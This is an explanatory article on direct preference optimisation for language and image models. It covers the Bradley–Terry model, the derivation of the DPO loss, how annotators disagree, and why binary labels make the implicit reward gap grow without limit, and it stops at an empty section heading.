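# Smoothed preference distributions in direct preference optimisation

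## How pairwise preferences train a generative model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, so that its outputs come closer to what people like. Each training example consists of a prompt, two outputs for that prompt, and a label showing which output a judge preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators in the same year. DPO treats every label as certain, but people often disagree about which output is better. Several later methods therefore smooth the preferences by replacing each label with an estimate of how often the chosen output would be preferred. These methods all alter the same formula, the DPO loss, and their changes are hard to follow without knowing how it is derived.

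### Preference pairs, rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

A generative model first learns by imitating a large collection of text or images. The collection includes good and bad work, and imitation alone does not teach the model to favour the good. For example, Rafailov and colleagues note that a language model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore add a later stage of training based on human judgement. They usually ask people which of two answers is better, because that is often easier than writing a perfect answer.

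This data consists of preference pairs, each containing two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled the winner and the other the loser. The label is binary because it records only which output won. Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic containing 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two candidate replies and a label for the one that a human preferred. For image generators, the pair is two pictures made from one text prompt.

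Learning from pairs requires some assumption about how the quality of outputs produces the results of comparisons. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is mathematically equivalent to the Elo ratings of chess players. Every output y for a prompt x has a number r(x, y), its reward. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two outputs, the model sets the chance that the first beats the second at

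P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. This property will be important below. The model also places all outputs for a prompt on a single scale. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, the model predicts that judges will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real groups of judges may not be this consistent, so the single scale is an assumption about how people judge.

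The rewards themselves are unknown, and the traditional approach estimates them with a reward model, a separate network that scores an output and learns from human comparisons. Developers often build it from the language model itself, adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They then choose its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising

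−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the data, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the effect of this fitting as moving the reward model's predicted win probabilities towards the win rates found in the data. If seven judges in ten prefer the same output, a perfect fit puts the reward gap at about 0.85, since σ(0.85) ≈ 0.7.

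### Maximising reward without straying from the reference model

With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the generative model to produce whatever scores highest. This tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and a generator under pressure to raise the score can drift to outputs that score well and are bad, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, the frozen starting model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to output y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model. Training seeks the π that maximises

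E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E denotes the average over prompts and over the model's own outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over outputs drawn from π. It equals zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π concentrates on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce.

The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, relative to the reward. According to Lai and colleagues, when β is small, reward dominates, so the model moves far from the reference, its outputs become less varied, and training may become unstable or exploit flaws in the reward. A large β keeps the model close to the reference and limits how much reward it can gain.

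The older way to optimise this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of outputs that scored well. RLHF works, but it requires several networks and constant sampling during training, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable. DPO instead uses algebra to derive a loss with the same optimum.

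### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts by asking which model would maximise the objective if π could be any probability distribution at all. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β). The product is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), repairs this, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), where

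π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the divergence is left to minimise, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. The best model is therefore π_r, the reference model with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose, for example, that the reference model has only two possible replies to a prompt, gives each half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal model raises the probability of the better reply from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.5 the probability is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.99%.

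For real text this formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The reward of an output is thus β times its log-probability ratio, plus a term that is the same for every output to that prompt. The log-probability ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the optimal model to its probability under the reference model.

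What remains is to put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. The winner and the loser answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels, and the sum that nobody could compute disappears:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β · log(π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

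In the toy case with β = 0.5, the optimal model gives the two replies probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. The difference between their log-ratios is log(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2, and multiplying it by β recovers the reward difference of 1 that the example began with.

Preference probabilities now depend on the generative model alone. DPO replaces the unknown π_r with the model in training and chooses its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, as in fitting a reward model. It needs no separate reward network and no sampling during training. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found no loss of quality from leaving these out. Judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred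 DPO's 58% of the time.

However, DPO is exactly equivalent to RLHF only if π can be any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the identity between rewards and models for the tabular case, in which every output to every prompt has its own free parameter. A real network, it points out, can express only some of the possible reward functions, so DPO fits an approximation.

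Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection, about the reference model. At the optimum, the log-odds of the winner over the loser equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model makes the loser about twenty times as probable as the winner, its log-odds are −3. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the optimal log-odds are then −3 + 2 = −1, so the optimal model still gives the loser more often than the winner. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective only when the reference model is good enough to rule out such cases. That seems too strong, because the substitution into Bradley–Terry uses the reward difference, which is correctly 0.5 × 2 = 1 whichever output the model favours. Their argument does establish that DPO rewards improvement over the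 reference model, so a pair can look well learned even when the loser is still the more likely output.

### The implicit reward gap and the gradient

The quantity inside σ deserves a name, because every smoothing method acts on it. The implicit reward gap, h, is

h = β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

It is the lead, in units of reward, that the current model implicitly gives to the winner. The symbol follows *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), the paper that introduced geometric DPO. With it, the DPO loss for one pair is simply

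L = −log σ(h),

and training minimises the average of L over all pairs. Training normally starts from the reference model itself, where all the ratios equal 1, so h = 0 for every pair at the outset.

Changing the model's parameters θ by a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss. The gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(−h) · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)).

The expression in the final brackets determines the gradient's direction, and a step against the gradient makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The factor σ(−h), which equals 1 − σ(h), scales the pair's gradient. It is the probability that the current model, treated as a reward model, assigns to the loser being preferred.

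| h | Implied chance that the winner wins, σ(h) | Loss, −log σ(h) | Weight in the gradient, σ(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

At h = 2, a pair has about a quarter of its initial weight, and at h = 5 little more than a hundredth. A pair that the model orders wrongly, at h = −2, has a weight of 0.881. Training therefore focuses mostly on pairs that the model still orders wrongly or barely separates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. However, the weight does not reach zero at any finite h, so for a fixed label no finite h minimises the loss.

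The same h corresponds to very different changes in a model at different settings of β, so comparing two methods by h alone is not very informative. In one set of experiments, Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5. At β = 0.1, a gap of h = 2 means that the two log-ratios differ by 20, so the odds of the winner over the loser have grown by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The change per word is much smaller because the probability of a long text is a product of many small factors. Spread over 200 words, a difference of 20 amounts to 0.1 per word.

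The loss does not fix the probability of either output separately. If the winner becomes somewhat less probable and the loser much less probable, h rises and the loss falls.

### Diffusion models

Most of the above also applies to images, but DPO needs the probability that the model assigns to a particular output, which is hard to compute for the most common kind of image generator.

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps. Its training runs the process in the other direction. Starting from a real picture x₀, a fixed procedure adds a little random noise at a time until, after T steps, nothing recognisable is left. The noisy picture at any step t is available in one calculation:

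x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from near 1 to near 0 as t grows. When ᾱ_t = 0.25, for instance, the picture is at half its original strength and the noise at 87% of full strength. A network receives x_t, the step number and the text prompt, and learns to predict the noise. Its training loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖², where ε_θ(x_t) is the prediction.

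To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. Early steps settle the overall layout and later ones fill in detail. According to Lai and colleagues, the original design typically needs 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before.

For a language model, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network outputs those anyway. A diffusion model provides a probability for each small step from x_t to x_(t−1). But a great many different paths through the noise end in the same picture, and the probability of the picture is the total over all of them:

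p(x₀) = ∫ p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) dx₁ … dx_T.

Each of the T variables in this integral is an array as large as the picture, and the network that links them is highly nonlinear. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that ordinary diffusion training avoids the integral by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability, which amounts to minimising the denoising error. The probability itself can be evaluated by treating generation as a differential equation, but Lai and colleagues judge this too computationally demanding here, and add that gradients passed back through a whole trajectory can vanish or explode.

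### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Wallace and colleagues (2023) avoided the difficulty by attaching preferences to paths. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, applies the reward and the KL penalty to the whole sequence x₀, x₁, …, x_T, and the derivation above still holds with paths in place of outputs. Since each denoising step depends only on the current noisy picture, a path's log-ratio is a sum of T log-ratios, one per step, and each step has a simple Gaussian form.

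The sum still takes too much computation to use directly. A preference pair contains two finished pictures and no record of the paths that led to them, so the loss has to average over possible paths, and that average sits inside the function −log σ. Because this function is convex, the average of its values is never less than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average outside the function gives an upper bound on the loss, and minimising this bound is a reasonable substitute for minimising the loss itself. By the same inequality, a single randomly chosen step, multiplied by T, can replace the whole sum.

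The paths should be those by which the model would have generated the given picture, but these are hard to sample. Diffusion-DPO uses the forward noising process instead, which needs only the one-line formula for x_t. The log-ratio for a step then becomes a difference between two squared errors in predicting the noise. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets out the full chain of replacements.

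The resulting loss, in the form given by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, is

L = −log σ(−β · (s_w − s_l)),

where, for either picture,

s = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t)‖².

The score s compares the current model's denoising error with the reference model's on the same noisy picture. It is negative when the current model does better. For image models, β includes the factor T and a weight for the noise level, so its values are not comparable with those for language models.

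Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on both pictures, and training has lowered the error on the winner to 0.090 and raised it on the loser to 0.105. Then s_w = −0.010 and s_l = 0.005. With an illustrative β of 100, the quantity inside σ is 1.5, the implied chance that the winner is preferred is 82%, and the loss is 0.20.

That quantity, β · (s_l − s_w), serves as h. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets the term for each picture as an implicit reward at a single timestep, and the weight in the gradient is σ(−h) as before. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simpler surrogate, a weighted difference of the two scores with no logistic function around it. With this surrogate, a pair's weight in the gradient doesn't depend on how far apart the scores of its two pictures already are, so it can't replace the loss above for studying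 how labels affect the strength of training.

Substituting forward noise for the model's own paths is the weakest step. Strictly, the upper bound applies to paths drawn from the model, and random noise only approximates them. Lu and colleagues regard the resulting inaccuracy as the main cause of slow training. Their method, SmPO-Diffusion, instead estimates the path by inverting the generation process.

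A more basic limitation is that the loss is relative. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that Diffusion-DPO does not guarantee that the error on the winner falls steadily. If that error rises from 0.100 to 0.102 while the error on the loser rises to 0.115, then s_w − s_l = −0.013. The loss is lower than at the start of training, although the model has become worse at denoising the preferred picture.

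## What a preference probability measures when people disagree

A DPO label records one choice between two outputs. Another judge, or the same judge on another day, might have chosen differently. The preference probability measures this variation as the share of people, or of repeated judgements, that would favour the chosen output. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define it as the chance that an annotator (a person who labels pairs) drawn at random from a population prefers one output to the other for a given prompt. It therefore depends on the population as well as the pair. Doctors and patients, for example, could have different preference probabilities for the same two pieces of medical advice.

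p̂ is an estimate because nobody can ask the whole population. It ranges from 0.5 to 1 because, by convention, the winner is the output with more support. If 30% of votes favour the first output, the second is the winner and p̂ = 0.7.

### Four ways to arrive at 60:40

Suppose that 60% of judgements favour output A and 40% favour output B. At least four quite different situations can produce this split.

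Everyone may find the two outputs, A and B, nearly equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, A has a 60% chance of being preferred, and a judge who answered the same question many times would choose B about 40% of the time.

Alternatively, there may be two groups with firm and opposite views. For example, six people in ten might always prefer a short answer and the other four a long one.

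Some labels may be mistakes. If a share e of labels is wrong and the true preference probability is p, the observed probability is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With p = 0.7 and e = 0.25, this is 0.6.

Finally, the prompt may be ambiguous. If 60% of judges prefer A and 40% prefer B because they read the prompt differently, they may still agree completely about which output suits each reading.

These cases can produce the same vote share. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same shares, so no amount of anonymous voting reveals the true mixture. Asking the same judges the same question twice would distinguish near-equality from firm disagreement, and rewriting the prompt would expose an ambiguity. The distinction matters because labels need correcting when they are mistaken, but not when two groups disagree. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun,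 2026) sorts labels into correct, reversed and tied during training, but its tied class covers any pair without a clear direction, whatever the reason.

### Ties and strength of preference

When judges have to pick one output, those who see no difference choose more or less at random, which moves the vote share towards 0.5. When they may declare a tie, the estimate p̂ depends on how ties are counted. If four judges choose A, two choose B and four see a tie, dropping the ties gives p̂ = 0.67, while counting each tie as half a vote for each output gives 0.6.

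The better rule depends on why people declare ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α, so an output with a reward lead of d wins with probability σ(d − α). Davidson (1970) made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two outputs' chances of winning, which keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as under Bradley–Terry.

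Under Bradley–Terry, a reward lead of 1 gives a preference probability of 73%. If Davidson's model is set so that equal outputs tie half the time, dropping the ties gives exactly the same probability for that lead, and splitting them gives 62%. With Rao and Kupper's model set the same way, dropping the ties gives 81% and splitting them gives 68%. The treatment of ties can change p̂ by more than ten percentage points.

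Developers often discard such pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Meta's Llama 3 language models, who used only pairs with a clearly better reply for DPO. Data prepared this way contains few pairs with p̂ near 0.5.

Strength of preference is a separate matter. Every reader may prefer an essay without a spelling mistake to the same essay with one, so p̂ is close to 1 although nobody cares much. Bradley–Terry has a single number for both things, and it can only represent near-unanimity as a large reward gap. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the problem explicit by giving each prompt its own noise scale q:

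P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / q).

A reward gap of 2 with q = 1 and a gap of 4 with q = 2 both give a preference probability of 88%. Binary choices therefore determine only the ratio of the gap to q. Estimating the gap itself requires other data, such as judges' ratings of how much better the winner is.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked annotators whether one reply was slightly better, better or much better than the other. In three parts of the dataset, all labelled through one contractor, ratings peaked near "better" for each reply. In the multilingual part, labelled through another contractor, they peaked near zero, which means no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either way, "better" may not mean the same thing throughout the dataset.

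### How often people disagree

Most preference datasets keep one label per pair, but a few keep several votes.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (text) | 10,461 | 4 | κ = 0.268; 39% of pairs split |
| HelpSteer2, before filtering (text) | about 12,000 | 3–5 | κ = 0.389; 24% of pairs split |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering (text) | 40,476 | 3 kept | κ = 0.890 |
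| HPD v2, test part (images) | 15,300 | 10 | two people agree 78.1% of the time |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version used here penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

In MultiPref, two annotators with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair of replies (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed these votes in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), along with the unfiltered votes behind Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. They counted a pair as split if annotators favoured different replies, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. On a stricter count that required a significant preference on each side, 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split.

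HelpSteer3-Preference has a high κ partly because Wang and colleagues filtered the votes. They collected three to five votes per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2. Suppose five annotators vote −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest votes are 1, 2 and 2, so a 3:2 split becomes unanimous and p̂ rises from 0.6 to 1. Such filtering is reasonable for producing a clean binary label, but it makes the remaining votes a poor basis for a preference probability.

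However, some of the discarded disagreement was not genuine. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings. Removing the most disputed samples then raised it to 0.791. In all, they left about half of the annotations out of the dataset. Because clarification and selection happened together, the figures do not show how much of the disagreement came from misunderstanding the task.

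For images, *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) had ten people rank each group of pictures in the test set of its dataset, HPD v2. Agreement depended heavily on which generators had made the two pictures. It was 93.1% between GLIDE, an early system, and the much better Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65.2% between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, version 1.4. If a random judge prefers one picture with probability p, two random judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p were the same for every pair, these rates would correspond to preference probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.78. Pairs of similar quality are common in DPO, since developers often draw both outputs from the same model.

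A later image dataset, HPDv3, has 9 to 19 votes for most of its pairs. But in *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained their scoring model only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This excludes the pairs for which a preference probability would add the most information to a binary label.

How much people agree also depends on how they are asked. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparing pairs and by giving scores from 1 to 5. The experts' rankings agreed more with comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with scores (0.697). HelpSteer2's original votes are differences between scores, so some of its disagreement may come from people using the rating scale differently.

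Zhang and colleagues examined split pairs by hand to find the causes of disagreement, allowing several causes for each pair. The length of the replies played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies, which annotators may miss or judge differently, in 14% and 24%. One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described such a server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Disagreement of this sort is hard to regard as random error. But the analysis doesn't show how often people disagree because two replies are nearly equal, since the selection had already removed pairs on which everyone's preference was slight.

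### From votes to an estimate

The simplest estimate of the probability that people prefer A is the fraction of votes for A. If the true share for A is p and n people vote independently, this fraction has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Calling the majority's choice the winner adds an upward bias, since the winner's share, p̂, can never fall below 0.5. The table shows what happens when the true split is 60:40.

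| Votes | Standard error of A's share | Average p̂ for the majority's choice | Chance that the majority favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 17% |

With ten votes there is also a 20% chance of an even split.

A single vote always gives p̂ = 1, so it doesn't show how divided people are on that pair. One vote per pair is usual. The HPD v2 training set, for example, has 645,090 comparisons, each from a single annotator. Three votes can give only 0.67 or 1. On a standard 95% confidence interval, a 3:0 result is compatible with a true share as low as 44%, and a 6:4 result with anything from 31% to 83%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at a 60:40 split would take 96 votes.

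Adding one imaginary vote for each side pulls estimates from small samples towards 0.5, so a 1:0 vote gives 0.67 and a 3:0 vote gives 0.8. If each pair has only one vote, however, the preferred response always gets 0.67, a value that depends entirely on the choice to add imaginary votes. Estimating how pairs differ then requires another source, often a reward model trained on many similar comparisons.

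Sampling error also makes any such estimate harder to test. Halpern and colleagues note that the squared difference between predictions and observed vote shares overstates the true error. The excess averages p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true preference probability and n is the number of votes. If 60% of people prefer one response and only three vote, even a perfect prediction has a squared error of 0.08 on average.

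### Hidden context and the Borda count

When voters want different things, collecting more votes does not settle what a single reward should mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They write u(a, z) for the value of output a in context z, and ask what happens when a Bradley–Terry reward û(a), which cannot depend on z, is fitted to comparisons pooled over all contexts.

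Their theorem is that û ranks outputs by their Borda count, after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival that a voter ranks below them. Here the Borda count of an output is its average probability of beating the others:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b P(a beats b),

where A is the set of possible outputs. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any reward. The reason is fairly simple. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps rewards finite, the best fit makes each output's total predicted win rate equal to its total observed win rate. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the outputs that win more often on average must receive the higher rewards.

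Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises school students on college admission. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and value a reply that omits the grant at 1 and one that mentions it at 0. The grant is decisive for the other 20%, who value the reply that omits it at 0 and the one that mentions it at 10.

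| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average value | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of votes | 80% | 20% |

The reply with the grant does more good on average, but the fitted reward is higher for the other reply by log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If the grant were worth 1,000 to the poorer students, the votes and the fitted gap would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Recovery is possible in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average value are independent and have the same distribution for every output. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

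With three or more outputs, the Borda count can rank one output above another that a majority prefers. Suppose that 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, but B beats C unanimously, so B's average win rate against the other two is 70% and A's is 60%. A Bradley–Terry fit to these shares gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A preference probability computed from fitted rewards can therefore differ from the vote share even when the data is perfect.

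DPO datasets often contain only two outputs per prompt, in which case the Borda count follows the majority. Pooling still occurs because one network has to fit all the prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this on the Anthropic dialogues described in the previous section, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of cases, one trained on the harmlessness data in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

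### Separating average reward from disagreement

A reward model can predict two numbers per output, an average and a spread, instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this, and Zhang and colleagues developed it for datasets with several votes. Zhang and colleagues' version was somewhat better than chance at identifying strongly divided pairs in MultiPref. It scored 0.615, where guessing would score 0.5 and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458.

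Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address a weakness in this approach. They treat the value of an output as a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A 60:40 split can now come from a small difference in means or from a larger one with more disagreement. But comparisons do not settle which. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, just as with the prompt-specific noise scale above.

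Their solution is to add information about single outputs. For each one, the model also learns from two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the chances of a yes are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ takes those values, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, an output with an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. An output with chances of 69% and 31% has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2. A comparison between the two outputs would be 50:50 and would not show this difference in spread.

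Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. When they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% using Bradley–Terry with vote shares as labels, 73.2% using the bell-curve model without thresholds, and between 78.4% and 82.1% using the versions with thresholds. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, Bradley–Terry scored 59.3%, higher than the 56.3% of the version that had done best on RewardBench.

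It is also unclear how much of the improvement on RewardBench comes from separating disagreement from quality. The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the new model had information about quality that the models it was compared with lacked. These labels also do not directly measure how much people disagree.

The bell curve itself describes two opposed groups poorly. In the grant example, the reply with the grant has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the reply without it has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Given these correct values, the formula predicts that 38% of users prefer the reply without the grant, but 80% do.

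## How binary labels lead to over-optimisation

Papers on DPO use "overfitting" and "over-optimisation" for two different problems that can arise from treating a single vote per pair as certain. The first is a property of the loss, under which the implicit reward gap h between the winner and the loser grows without limit. The second concerns the outputs, whose true quality stalls or falls while training continues to improve the fitted objective. Smoothing acts directly on the gap, so its value depends on how closely the gap is connected to output quality.

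### An unlimited gap and falling quality

A gap that grows forever can be harmless. Suppose a prompt asks for the answer to a sum, only two replies are possible, and everyone prefers the correct one. As h grows, the model gives the wrong reply less often, until it almost never does.

When people are split 60:40 between two outputs, unlimited training on a binary label makes the model give one output every time. If this is the more popular output, average approval still rises, although the replies lose all variety. But a label based on a single vote will favour the less popular output 40% of the time, and the model then learns to give the output that most people like less.

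Quality can also fall while every gap stays small. If the winning summaries in a dataset tend to be longer, DPO may teach a model to write padded ones. The gaps on the training pairs could still be small and in the right direction, because those pairs do not include the padded summaries the model now writes.

The case against binary labels therefore requires showing that they produce an unlimited gap, and then that this gap makes the outputs worse.

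### Why the gap has no limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, made the argument for the first step, and Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, gave a sharper version. It rests on four premises:

1. Each pair has one label, or several that agree, so the observed preference probability is 1.
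2. The loss for a pair, −log σ(h), falls as h rises, whatever the value of h.
3. The model is flexible enough to raise h on every training pair at once.
4. Training continues for as long as the loss can fall.

If all four hold, h tends to infinity on every pair, and the loser's probability vanishes relative to the winner's.

The first premise holds for most datasets even when people disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair whose true preference probability is 0.8. Even three independent votes on such a pair would be unanimous 52% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. Under such a reward, the optimal model never produces the losing response, however large the penalty for departing from the reference model.

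The second premise is a fact about the logistic function. To support the third, Fisch and colleagues assume that no output appears in more than one pair and that every output has its own free parameter. They prove that the gap is then infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for any positive β. These assumptions are extreme, but they argue that the setting resembles practice, where a model may have billions of parameters and each pair may have only one or a few labels.

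It may seem odd that β makes no difference, since its purpose is to limit departure from the reference model. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the approach to the extreme solution but cannot change where it leads. A simple case shows how. Suppose a single free parameter sets the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios, and training follows the gradient at a constant rate. Starting from h = 0, the gap after a training time t satisfies

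h + e^h − 1 = β² · t.

At β = 0.1, the log-ratios differ by 20 when h = 2. At β = 0.5, the same difference requires h = 10, and training takes about 105 times as long to reach it. A larger β therefore greatly delays the policy's departure from the reference model but does not prevent it.

The same formula shows that the fourth premise is weak, because once h is large, it grows only as the logarithm of the training time. With β fixed, reaching h = 5 takes 18 times as long as reaching h = 2, and reaching h = 10 takes about 2,600 times as long as reaching h = 2. These figures are only rough estimates, since a real network does not learn each pair separately at a constant rate. They suggest that ordinary training ends long before any gap is close to infinite, and that the model's state when training ends matters more than the limit.

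Reward models have the same problem because they are trained on the same labels with the same logistic loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF often avoids it because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, though developers can still stop training early.

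### Where the probability goes

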